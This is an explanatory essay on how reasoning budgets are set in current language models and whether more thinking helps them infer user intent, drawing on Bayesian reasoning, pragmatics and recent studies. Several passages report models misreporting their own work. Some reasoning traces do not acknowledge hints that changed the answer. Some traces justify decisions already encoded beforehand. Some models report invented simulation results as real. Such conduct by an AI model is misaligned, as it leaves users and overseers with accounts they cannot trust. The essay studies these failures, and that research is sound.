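# Reasoning Budgets and How Reliably Language Models Infer What a User Wants

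## Reasoning budgets, user intent and what "needed" means

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Since late 2024, developers have offered models that write out their working before they answer, restating the problem, trying an approach, noticing mistakes and going back. These are reasoning models, and the text of their working is the trace. A reasoning budget is how much of this working a model may do, or is told to do, before it answers. Whether a model needs a large budget to understand what a user wants is a practical question, because the trace adds waiting time and uses tokens whether or not it helps.

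The word "reasoning" claims less than it seems to. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, a guide to how developers build these settings, warns against taking it literally: it means only that the model outputs an intermediate text that works through the task step by step. Developers get this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In the recipe that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its R1 model in January 2025, the model attempted maths and coding problems whose answers software could check, and it earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody graded the trace. The model came to write long working, and to correct itself along the way, because that tended to end in right answers. (No symbolic checker exists for "what did this person mean?", which is one reason to test the matter separately instead of reading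 it off maths scores.)

OpenAI tells developers that its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Its API never shows these tokens, but OpenAI bills for them as output. Google can return a summary of the reasoning trace but charges for the full trace.

### Four ways to set the budget

The crudest control is an on/off switch. In Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, a reply normally starts with a marker that opens the reasoning trace, and a second marker closes it before the answer begins. To switch thinking off, the software writes both markers with nothing in between. The model continues from text in which the thinking is already over, so it goes straight to the answer. Raschka explains that this works because Alibaba trained the model on examples with full traces and examples with empty ones.

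A token cap limits thinking without turning it off. Software counts the tokens in the reasoning trace and ends it at a set number, so the model must answer from the reasoning it has so far. Qwen3 can answer from a shortened trace although its developers never trained it to; it gained the ability from being trained to switch thinking on and off. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra specifically for this. It cut complete traces at random points and kept the original final answers, so the model practiced reaching an answer from partial reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts a cap of up to 24,576 tokens, but Google Cloud's *Thinking* calls this a soft limit, and the model may run over or under it.

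A limit that covers both thinking and the visible reply stops generation when it is reached, without first closing the reasoning trace. OpenAI warns that this can happen before any visible text appears, so the developer pays for the request but gets no reply. A blank reply caused by this truncation is not evidence that the model misunderstood the user.

The third control is the trained effort level. The model receives a label such as low, medium or high, usually in the system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's message), and it has learned to write shorter or longer traces accordingly. It still ends the trace itself, which is what "natural stopping" means. Raschka describes two ways to train this, which developers can combine. They can show the model example responses of the right length for each label. Or they can put a price on tokens during reinforcement learning and let the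 price depend on the label. Thinking Machines Lab did the latter for its Inkling model, where effort is a number between 0 and 1. The lab has not published its formula, but in outline the reward would be

reward = correctness − λ(*e*) × tokens written

where *e* is the requested effort and λ(*e*) is the price per token, which is high when *e* is low. Some invented numbers show what this does. Say a 6,000-token trace lifts the chance of a right answer from 50% to 90%, a gain of 0.4 in expected reward. At a price of 0.0001 per token the trace costs 0.6, and training pushes the model away from writing it. At 0.00001 it costs 0.06, and training favours it.

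So a low-effort trace differs from a truncated high-effort trace, because training has taught the model to leave out the tokens that contributed too little, at least on the training problems.

Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, used a harsher rule for Kimi K3. On simple checkable tasks, a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, but any answer that exceeded its token budget scored −1, even if it was correct. Moonshot first trained a maximum-effort version, then tightened the budget to produce high- and low-effort versions. It did this separately for general tasks, general agents (models that act through tools) and coding agents, then merged the nine resulting models by distillation, which means training one model to imitate the others.

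Because the behaviour comes from training, the label alone does little. DeepSeek V4's top setting includes an instruction to use maximum effort, and Raschka points out that the same words would not have the same effect on another model. Moonshot found with an earlier model that training with a fixed budget can make a model overfit to short solutions and lose the ability to benefit from longer ones. It addressed this by alternating training phases with and without the budget, which cut the tokens generated by about 25 to 30% with little change in benchmark scores. This suggests that a fair part of the usual reasoning trace was unnecessary on those benchmarks, but they were mostly exam-style tests and did not test how well a model infers what people want.

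Finally, developers can let the model decide how long to reason. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that Claude models decide whether to think on each request based on the input's complexity, so a simple factual question may get no trace and a tricky debugging task a long one. The effort level shifts the threshold. At the highest level Claude always thinks, and at the lowest it skips thinking for simple tasks. OpenAI once tried making the choice outside the model, with a router in GPT-5 that sorted messages into quick and slow processing. Raschka thinks it was probably "more miss than hit" and can no longer find it in the interface. Letting the model decide may be a particular problem for inferring intent, because a short, plain-looking message can be easy to misread, and the model has to judge its difficulty from those same few words.

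Developers can combine these controls. NVIDIA, for example, lets a user add a hard cap to either of Nemotron's thinking modes. An effort level may also govern more than thinking. Anthropic's reference page, *Effort*, describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" that affects every token of a response, including the model's calls to outside tools. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* adds that, in a coding agent, the setting also affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it goes before checking in with the user. At low effort, the model is more likely to ask for context than to spend tokens working something out.

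### What current models offer

Over two years, the industry has moved from offering reasoning as a separate product to making it a setting on one product. AI Central's *The Thinking Dial* traces this change from OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, a reasoning model that users had to switch to, through Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which had a toggle and a token budget, to the effort levels that all the large developers now use. These levels have been replacing explicit token caps. According to AWS, which resells Claude, Anthropic deprecated its token budget on Claude Opus 4.6 and dropped support for it on Opus 4.7. Google replaced token budgets with levels from Gemini 3 onwards, and its *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes the levels as relative guidelines, not strict token guarantees.

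The option to turn reasoning off is also disappearing, at least from the strongest models. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work and rejects any request that sets its effort to "none". Google Cloud's *Berpikir*, the Indonesian edition of its page on thinking, lists no setting below "low" for any Gemini 4 model. The table shows the situation for selected models in November 2026.

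| Model | Least thinking a developer can request | Default level | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low | high | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low | medium | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | no thinking before the reply begins | high | Anthropic |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | off | medium | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low | medium | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 | none | medium | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | low | high | Google Cloud |
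| Gemini 4 Argon | low | medium | Google Cloud |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | minimal | minimal | Google Cloud |

For several flagship models, then, developers can no longer turn thinking off to test whether no thinking is enough. The closest test is whether the "low" setting is enough. Even at "low", some replies come without a thinking trace, since Claude can skip thinking on simpler problems and Google Cloud does not guarantee thinking on every request.

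### What a user means

Developers' documentation gives mixed guidance on whether reasoning helps a model infer intent. Google gives "Is this email asking for a meeting or just providing information?" as an example of an easy task for which thinking could be turned off. OpenAI says reasoning tokens help a model recover from ambiguity. Neither page reports a measurement, and both could be right, because "understanding intent" covers several different inferences.

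A user might ask an assistant with access to their email and calendar, "Can you tell the team I can't make it on Thursday?"

- The literal content is a question about ability. "Yes" would be a complete answer to it.
- The implied meaning is a request to send the message now. "It" is Thursday's meeting, and the wording suggests that the meeting will go ahead without the user, who did not ask to cancel it. Linguists use the word implicature for what a speaker conveys in this way without saying it.
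- The goal is that colleagues don't sit waiting and can plan around the absence.
- The unstated requirements are conditions the user would expect any sensible helper to meet. The message should reach the people who are attending and nobody else, and it should sound like the user. It should also leave out the reason, which the assistant can see in the calendar: a hospital appointment.

A model can get any one of these right and another wrong. An assistant that promptly sends a courteous note mentioning the hospital has understood the implied request and served the goal, but the user will still be furious. The example can also require theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe or want, because the assistant may have to work out whether the team already knows. If the calendar shows two meetings on Thursday, the request is underspecified, meaning it leaves open something the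 assistant must know to carry it out. The right response may then be abstention, which includes asking first.

Following explicit instructions is a separate skill from inferring what a user left unsaid. If the user had added "keep it under 50 words, no exclamation marks, copy in Priya", a short program could check those conditions. A model could satisfy all of them and still disclose the hospital appointment, or write a tactful message that runs to 60 words. Results about one skill therefore don't transfer to the other without further evidence. For example, Anthropic recommends high effort on Claude Haiku 5.5 for strict instruction following, but that is no reason to think Haiku needs high effort to infer unstated wishes. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 at lower effort levels limits its work to what the user asked for. This is useful when the request is complete, but the model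 may miss what the user wanted if they left part of it unsaid.

### What counts as reliable

The usual measure is average accuracy, the share of requests that a model interprets correctly. It is the easiest measure to collect, but it leaves out a lot of information.

An accuracy score doesn't measure agreement, which is whether the model gives the same reading when someone reruns or rewords a request. Reruns can differ because models normally pick each token partly at random. For example, two models could both score 90%. Model A reads nine requests in ten correctly on every run and always misreads the tenth, while Model B has a 90% chance of reading each request correctly on any run. If each request has just two possible readings, A agrees with itself on every rerun, but two runs of B agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Taking the majority answer of three independent runs would raise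 B's accuracy to about 97% but wouldn't change A's. Agreement alone is weak evidence that a reading is correct, because A repeats the same errors on every run.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how well whole conversations go. A user makes one request after another, and a single misreading can spoil the result. If a model is right 90% of the time on each of eight independent requests, it gets all eight right with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. At 95% per request the figure is 66%, so a gain of 5 percentage points (pp) on single requests becomes a gain of 23 pp on conversations. To complete 90% of these conversations without a misreading, the model would need to be right about 98.7% of the time on each request.

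That result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If misreadings cluster, say because one user phrases things unusually, as many as 90% of the conversations could be free of misreadings at the same average accuracy. If misreadings are spread as evenly as possible, as few as 20% would be. Single-message tests cannot distinguish these cases. Still, small differences between budgets may matter more in use than they appear to on a benchmark.

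### Three things "needed" could mean

People who say a model needs a large reasoning budget to understand users may be making any of three claims, each requiring different evidence.

They may mean that no low budget is good enough, which is the strict sense of "needed". A single low-budget set-up that meets the required standard would refute this claim. A low budget is, roughly, thinking switched off, the lowest effort level or a few hundred tokens of trace, and a large one is the upper effort levels or many thousands of tokens. The standard depends on the use. More misreadings are acceptable from an assistant that drafts a message for its user to check than from one that sends the message itself. The claim also requires that a large budget does meet the standard. If both budgets fall short, the problem is probably something other than too little thinking.

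The claim also goes out of date, because the performance a "low" setting gives varies by model. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 at lower effort settings often outperforms earlier models at "xhigh", the second-highest level. A finding that low effort failed on a 2025 model may therefore not hold for newer ones.

A weaker claim is that a larger budget improves results. Testing this requires running the same model on the same requests at different budgets. The weaker claim can easily be true when the strict claim is false. For example, if an application requires 95% accuracy and a model scores 96% at low effort and 98% at high effort, the extra thinking helped but wasn't needed. The size of the gain matters as well as its direction. It also matters which of the measures above improves, because extra thinking might raise average accuracy without changing agreement.

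The claim that a larger budget is the *best* way to improve results needs the most demanding comparison, because it has to be tested against other uses of the same money and time, such as a bigger model, several short runs and a vote, more background in the prompt, or a question to the user. Raschka gives an example of such a trade-off, though not one about intent. The curves of benchmark score against cost for the three sizes of GPT-5.6 overlap, so a smaller model at higher effort sometimes matches a larger one at lower effort. For the message about Thursday, the cheapest fix might be a standing instruction never to mention health matters, but an experiment that varied only the budget would not test that option.

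## What extra thinking can and cannot add to reading intent

The case for giving a model a large budget to work out what a user means rests on four premises.

1. To read intent, a model has to weigh several possible goals against the evidence it has.
2. A model that answers immediately often leaves some of that evidence unused.
3. Written thinking brings the unused evidence in.
4. More thinking brings in more of it, and adds no errors of its own.

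If all four claims held, a larger reasoning budget could only improve a model's reading of the user's intent. Some are much stronger than others, and the hardest to defend is the claim that more thinking adds no errors.

### Weighing goals against evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the idea of weighing goals exact. For a goal *g* and evidence *e*,

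P(*g* | *e*) = P(*e* | *g*) × P(*g*) / Σ P(*e* | *g′*) × P(*g′*)

P(*g*) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the evidence is considered. P(*e* | *g*) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the user has that goal. The sum runs over all candidate goals so that their probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user pastes in a paragraph and writes "make this shorter", and that 80% of people who send this message want general tightening while 20% have a word limit to meet. Earlier in the conversation, the user mentioned that an application form has a limit. The likelihood of that remark is 0.05 for someone who only wants tighter prose and 0.9 for someone with a limit to meet. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for general tightening and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for a word limit. The remark therefore raises the probability of a word limit from 0.2 to 0.18 / 0.22, or about 0.82,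 so the assistant should now count words.

Now suppose the user made that remark in a different chat, which the model cannot see. The probability of the word limit stays at 0.2, and ten thousand tokens of thinking give the model no grounds for changing it. The model writes its trace from the prompt and some random numbers, and neither contains anything about the form. In the notation of information theory, with *G* for the goal, *X* for the prompt and *T* for the trace, I(*G*; *T* | *X*) = 0: the trace carries no information about the goal beyond what the prompt already holds. If the priors are right, a model that always chooses general tightening will be right for 80% of these users, and no budget will raise that figure. (If the model could see the whole conversation and found no such remark, the silence would itself be evidence, and the word limit would fall to 0.02 / 0.78, under 3%.)

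Asking the user would help, if the answer is worth the interruption, and so would remembering the other chat or seeing the form. When higher effort leads a coding agent to open more files, the new evidence comes from the files. Thinking alone can draw only on the prompt and what the model learned in training. The model can still use these to infer that a length limit may apply if, for instance, the pasted paragraph reads like a personal statement, since application forms usually have such limits.

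The rational speech act model applies the same rule to the choice of words. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, treat understanding as an inference about a speaker who picks words in order to be informative. The model has a literal listener L₀, a speaker S who anticipates that listener, and a pragmatic listener L who reasons about the speaker:

- L₀(object | word) = equal shares among the objects the word is true of
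- S(word | object) ∝ L₀(object | word)^λ
- L(object | word) ∝ P(object) × S(word | object)

The number λ sets how strongly the speaker prefers informative words. Suppose there are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, with λ = 1 and equal priors, and the speaker, who can use only one word, says "blue". A literal listener would split evenly between the two blue objects. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits no other object, so that speaker says "blue" only a third of the time. A speaker who meant the blue square has no unique word for it and says "blue" half the time. The pragmatic listener therefore puts 60% on the blue square and 40% on the circle. The same reasoning applies to "make this shorter". A user with a 150-word limit could have written "cut this to 150 words" with almost no extra effort, so the vaguer request is slight evidence that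 they don't have that limit in mind.

One can object that a system may reach the right reading without weighing anything. "Can you pass the salt?" is a request by long habit, and nobody needs to list alternatives to see it. Listing them isn't practical anyway. Lecture notes from Stanford CS224U count among the model's limitations a lexicon that someone has to specify by hand, the need to reason about all possible utterances, and poor scalability. The reply is that Bayes' rule describes how the answer should depend on the evidence, whatever procedure produces it. A model that tightens the prose in the same way whether or not the user mentioned the form has gone wrong. So the premise survives as a standard for the answer, but it gives no reason to think the weighing has to happen in writing. (Whether human listeners work through alternatives is itself disputed.)

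### What an immediate answer leaves unused

Models that answer without reasoning first often handle evidence badly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested five open models without reasoning on two games. In Twenty Questions, the model had to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. In ProteinWorld, it had to identify one of eight fictional proteins from test results, with all the relevant probabilities given in the prompt. After a few observations, the models' stated probabilities were far from what Bayes' rule required. They ended up giving the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a program that applied the rule exactly.

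*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is closer to inferring what a user wants. A simulated traveller with hidden preferences chose among three flights in each of five rounds, and the model had to predict the choices. Gemma 2, a small Google model, got 37% right after both the first round and the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. The accuracy of a program that used Bayes' rule rose from 58% to 81%. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that untrained models often fall back on a rule of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

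Training may be part of the reason. *Embers of autoregression* uses Bayes' rule to predict that a model trained to continue text will lean towards outputs that are common in general, even when the input should determine the answer. Asked to "make this shorter", such a model would tend to tighten the text in the usual way.

A model can also infer something about a user and then fail to use it. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models a series of ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then asked them to identify the type and predict the user's rating of an unseen item. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Inference itself can also get worse during an interaction. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' belief updates in repeated games were roughly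 Bayesian at first but became less so as play went on.

These tasks may not be comparable to the request to shorten a paragraph, because they require adding up many small clues and that request depended on one remark. Filbry and colleagues found that newer models without reasoning frequently named the right protein but misjudged its probability. That error is tolerable when an assistant only needs the most likely goal, but not when it must judge whether it is sure enough to send an email. But real conversations are also full of small clues (tone, earlier corrections, the files a user has open), and Qiu and colleagues' models got the choice itself wrong. The strongest of those models were Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, which are old, so the 37% is a poor guide to how a 2026 model performs with thinking off or at its lowest setting.

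### Serial computation

There is also a theoretical reason to expect immediate answers to miss things. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A longer prompt gives each layer more to process but doesn't increase the number of consecutive steps. Each token the model writes goes back in as input and allows another pass through the layers. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the network's depth limits the number of consecutive steps a model can take without a reasoning trace, but writing *T* intermediate tokens can raise that number to *T*.

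Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the length of a reasoning trace affects what a transformer can compute, assuming some standard conjectures about computational difficulty. A transformer that answers without a trace cannot simulate every finite-state machine (a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input). It also cannot always tell whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. A trace that grows with the logarithm of the input's length adds little. A trace that grows in proportion to the input lets a suitably built transformer simulate any finite-state machine. If the trace can grow as any polynomial of the input's length, such a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

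In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the theory on a puzzle much like following an object through a series of rotations, with 60 possible final positions. Small transformers that wrote down the running results were right every time, for up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced those results with filler, accuracy fell to chance, between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained without writing down running results could follow about 30 rotations with four layers and about 110 with eight.

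None of this shows that reading intent needs a trace. The theorems concern problems where each step depends on the result of the one before, and they describe what happens as inputs grow very long. Weighing clues looks different, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of independent clues and their order doesn't matter. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which a fixed number of layers can compute for a list of any length. He and colleagues expect single-pass models to manage jobs such as classifying and routing. They argue that on any task one pass can solve, a reasoning model spends compute on a trace it could omit without doing worse.

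But a network may not have learned to do everything it could do in one pass. One of their puzzles had a single-pass solution, but models without a trace got only a quarter of the cases right at the longest length because they never learned that solution in training. Something similar may explain why Filbry and colleagues' models did so badly at what is mostly multiplication. And some requests do contain a serial problem. If a user writes "move the second paragraph to the end, undo the change before last, then do the same to the other section", the model can't know what the user wants without keeping track of the edits.

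### Whether the trace does the work

Filbry and colleagues ran three of the models in their games both with and without reasoning, and reasoning made a large difference. With it on, the three models gave probabilities close to the exact ones on the simpler version of the protein task, regardless of how many test results they had seen. In Twenty Questions, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers.

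The protein task supplied the likelihoods, however, and in Twenty Questions the researchers took them from the model's own judgements. A user who types "make this shorter" gives the model no likelihoods. The experiment is therefore good evidence that thinking helps a model combine clues, but much weaker evidence that it helps a model judge how strongly a remark points to one intention over another, which is probably the harder part of working out what people want.

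There is also evidence that a reasoning trace is neither sufficient nor always necessary. When Qiu and colleagues told their models to reason step by step about the flights, predictions did not meaningfully improve, but training did improve them. They fine-tuned Gemma on transcripts of the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its early wrong guesses, and accuracy after five rounds rose from 37% to 76%. The transcripts contained recommendations and the user's replies, with no reasoning to imitate, so the model had learned to use the evidence in an immediate answer. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) pooled results from many earlier experiments and found that step-by-step prompting helped mainly with maths and logic, with much smaller gains elsewhere. A defender of large budgets can reasonably reply that both prompting results come from ordinary models, and that developers have since trained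 models to reason. Filbry and colleagues' results support that reply for combining clues.

The reasoning trace may also not reflect what produced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on, though a faithful trace can still be invalid. The usual test, which goes back to Turpin and colleagues, plants a cue in the question and checks whether the model acknowledges using it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open reasoning models with six kinds of hint taken from Chen and colleagues. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. For hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user, the rate was 53.9%. Such hints are crude evidence of what a user wants, and in nearly half the cases where they changed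 the answer, the reasoning did not acknowledge them.

These percentages are uncertain. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than models without reasoning training.

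Other researchers study a network's internal activity to see when it settles on an answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to predict whether a model would call an outside tool. The probe predicted this with high confidence before the model began its response, in some cases before it produced any reasoning tokens. When the researchers altered the activity to try to reverse the decision, the model's behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning trace often justified the new choice. Deciding whether to call a tool partly involves judging what the user is asking for, so this test is closer to reading intent than exam questions are.

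On exam questions, how well the written reasoning tracks the model's internal state depends on difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, a probe could recover the final answer well before it appeared in the text, while on tasks that need step-by-step computation the text may track the model's state better. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) looked for early answers in a smaller model and found none, but does not treat this as contradicting the earlier result. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) adds that an answer a probe can read early may not be one the model already favors or will keep.

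A trace that discusses both tightening and word limits is weak evidence that the model weighed them, and the model may have considered the form even if the trace never mentions it. Comparing answers with thinking on and off avoids this problem because it measures how thinking changes the answer, whether or not the trace accurately describes the model's reasoning.

### Whether more thinking only helps

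A long trace gives a model more chances to find a missed clue, but also to misuse one. Suppose the model returns to the remark about the form and counts it as new evidence. The products become 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162 and 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.002, and the probability of a word limit rises to 99%. It should still be 82%, because the user has said nothing new.

Inventing evidence is worse. Without a remark from the user to go on, a model may write that the user is probably filling in a form, treat this as known a few paragraphs later, and cut the text to a limit that had a 20% chance of existing. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) describes this failure in models that explain people's emotions in videos. They treat an early interpretation as fact and use it to support further events that the video never showed, in an account that reads smoothly.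 Filbry and colleagues saw models make up numbers in a harder version of their protein task. The models recognised that they needed a simulation, could not run one, and reported invented output. More thinking would not have replaced the missing tool, but when the researchers let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, its probabilities came close to the correct ones.

In maths a model can often catch such slips because the steps are checkable. He and colleagues give a condition for when a single-pass checker can grade a trace: each step must follow directly from the input and a limited number of earlier steps. "The user mentioned a form" meets this condition because it can be checked against the conversation, but "So they care more about the limit than about keeping the anecdote" doesn't follow from anything there. For this reason, traces on social questions can go in circles. In one example from *Reasoning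 Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), Grok 3 mini considered many explanations for a character's sarcastic remark and remained undecided. The usual training on checkable problems may not help much. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) concluded from tests of early reasoning models that practice on maths and programming does not carry over to social reasoning.

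The best defence of large reasoning budgets is that surplus thinking is usually harmless, even though much of it adds nothing. On the simple protein task, Filbry and colleagues' reasoning models typically rechecked a correct result for thousands of redundant tokens. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that traces typically reach a point, often in a single step, after which the answer no longer changes. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. This evidence comes from tasks with definite answers, where a model has something to settle on. Filbry and colleagues also compared reasoning only with no reasoning and let the models choose the length, so the gains they found do not show that a large budget beats a small one.

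Some of the appeal of more thinking probably comes from an analogy with people. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised a contrast between quick, automatic judgement (System 1) and slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). The labels have spread to AI. He and colleagues discuss Jev, a model that answers in one pass and is described by its developer as "System One". The analogy is loose, because a hybrid model uses the same network with thinking on or off. The thinking trace adds further passes through that network rather than a second faculty that supervises the first. Esakkiraja and colleagues' results suggest that apparent deliberation can follow a choice the network had already encoded. People also understand most everyday requests without deliberating, so even a close analogy would place much of reading intent in System 1.

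## How budget comparisons can mislead

Many published comparisons of "more thinking" with "less thinking" also changed something else, and in some the amount of thinking barely changed.

### Three designs

The weakest design compares different models, such as a reasoning model from one developer and an ordinary model from another. The models differ in size, age and training as well as in thinking, so the comparison can't show how much of any gap comes from thinking. It can still refute the strict claim that no low budget is good enough.

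Comparing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from the same family removes many of these differences. But the reasoning model has had extra training, which may change its answers whether or not it writes a trace.

The best design runs one set of weights on the same requests at several budgets, so that any difference beyond chance comes from the budget setting. The setting may change more than the length of the reasoning, because a trained effort level can also change how a model reasons. This matters to a researcher who wants to know what the extra tokens do, but it hardly matters to a user deciding whether to turn the setting up.

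*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) had to combine the last two designs to test whether thinking makes models less prone to cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The study ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with thinking off and on. Thinking can't be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or the thinking version of Qwen3, so the study compared them with their non-reasoning siblings. In all four families the reasoning side was slightly more biased, but the difference was never reliable. Kraishan treats the Claude and GPT results as the cleaner evidence.

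Sorting finished answers by trace length can also mislead. Even if the answers all come from a single set of weights, the model determined the length of each trace, so the sort doesn't compare budgets.

### Long traces and hard questions

Models tend to write more when a question is hard, so long reasoning traces can have a higher error rate even when the reasoning helps. Suppose an assistant writes 300 tokens on each plain request and interprets 95% of them correctly, and writes 5,000 tokens on each puzzling request and interprets 60% correctly. Its error rate is then 40% with long traces and 5% with short ones. But if it would have interpreted only 40% of the puzzling requests correctly without reasoning, the long traces raised its accuracy on those requests by 20 percentage points.

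*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open reasoning model, became less accurate as its traces got longer on most of the benchmarks where it wasn't already close to a perfect score. The traces that hit the cap of 32,000 tokens were the least accurate. Problem difficulty explains only part of this. Lorup also ran the same problems several times and picked out 387 pairs of traces in which both attempted the same problem but only one was right. The shorter trace was right in 60% of those pairs.

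When Lorup stopped traces at regular points and forced an answer, accuracy went up with the budget. On the hard problems, letting 213 capped traces run on to 80,000 tokens gained another 32 correct answers out of 1,276. This is consistent with longer traces being wrong more often, if a long trace is often a sign that the model is struggling. Stopping it early doesn't resolve the difficulty, and it takes away the model's chance to recover.

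The same selection distorts results at late checkpoints. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) reports that only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's traces on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, were still running after 8,192 tokens. Accuracy among traces still running at late checkpoints stayed flat or fluctuated, even while accuracy over all the questions kept rising.

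The problem is probably worse for inferring intent. Vague messages are likely to be the ones that lead to long reasoning traces, and some of them don't contain enough information for anyone to tell what the user meant.

### Unfinished thinking

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave two Gemini 2.5 models thinking budgets of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose by more than 6 points between 256 and 1,024 tokens, then levelled off. It rose further on FRAMES, where a question requires combining several facts through some reasoning. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gains to truncation, since Gemini often could not finish its reasoning at the low budgets. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort level as at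 its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed.

The Gemini result is good evidence that 256 tokens is too few for a model that would normally write more, but weak evidence about a model that has learned to think briefly.

Carlon and colleagues let OpenAI's open gpt-oss models finish at low or medium effort, then cut the high-effort trace on the same question to the same length and took an answer from it. The finished traces were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than the cut ones. At a fixed 512-token checkpoint, most of the lower effort levels' advantage came from questions where they had finished and high effort had not. Where neither had finished, the differences were small and mixed. High effort could still be more accurate if it was allowed to finish.

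An experimenter can therefore make small budgets look bad by cutting off a long-winded model, or make them look good by imposing a deadline that only low effort can meet. To find out whether low effort is enough for reading intent, both settings need natural stopping. (Truncation may have affected one of the theory-of-mind studies as well.)

### The budget requested and the thinking done

Kraishan sent every request through one gateway, OpenRouter, with thinking caps of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and logged the reasoning tokens that came back. The averages per response were:

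| Cap requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude stayed within the token caps, and it never came near the larger ones. The gateway converted GPT-5.1's caps into an effort level, and all three caps produced practically the same amount of thinking. Nothing enforced the caps on R1 and Qwen3. When the limit was 1,024 tokens, 79% of R1's responses and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded it.

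With eight times the requested cap, GPT-5.1 wrote only two more tokens. Anyone who plotted its results against the cap would wrongly conclude that eight times the thinking made no difference. Kraishan instead analysed the tokens each model used, and found no model whose biases reliably shrank as it thought more. But no condition averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any item, so the finding doesn't cover the very large budgets that some people think models need to infer intent.

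Stating the limit in the prompt works no better. Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B prompts that stated limits from 512 to 16,384 tokens. On GPQA Diamond, the median reasoning trace was about 3,740 tokens with the 512-token limit and 3,925 with the 16,384-token limit. Only 1.9% of traces stayed within the 512-token limit.

Switching thinking off doesn't guarantee that a model stops reasoning either, because it can reason in the reply itself. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used another model to check the visible text of six models' replies for steps of inference, and human annotators agreed with it on 98.8% of the cases they reviewed. With thinking off or at its minimum, the six models still showed reasoning in 5% of answers to yes-or-no questions, 46% of answers to multiple-choice questions and nearly all open-ended answers (99.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash). When the models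 were strictly told to give only the answer, the open-ended average fell to 62%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points in the five models that can switch thinking off entirely.

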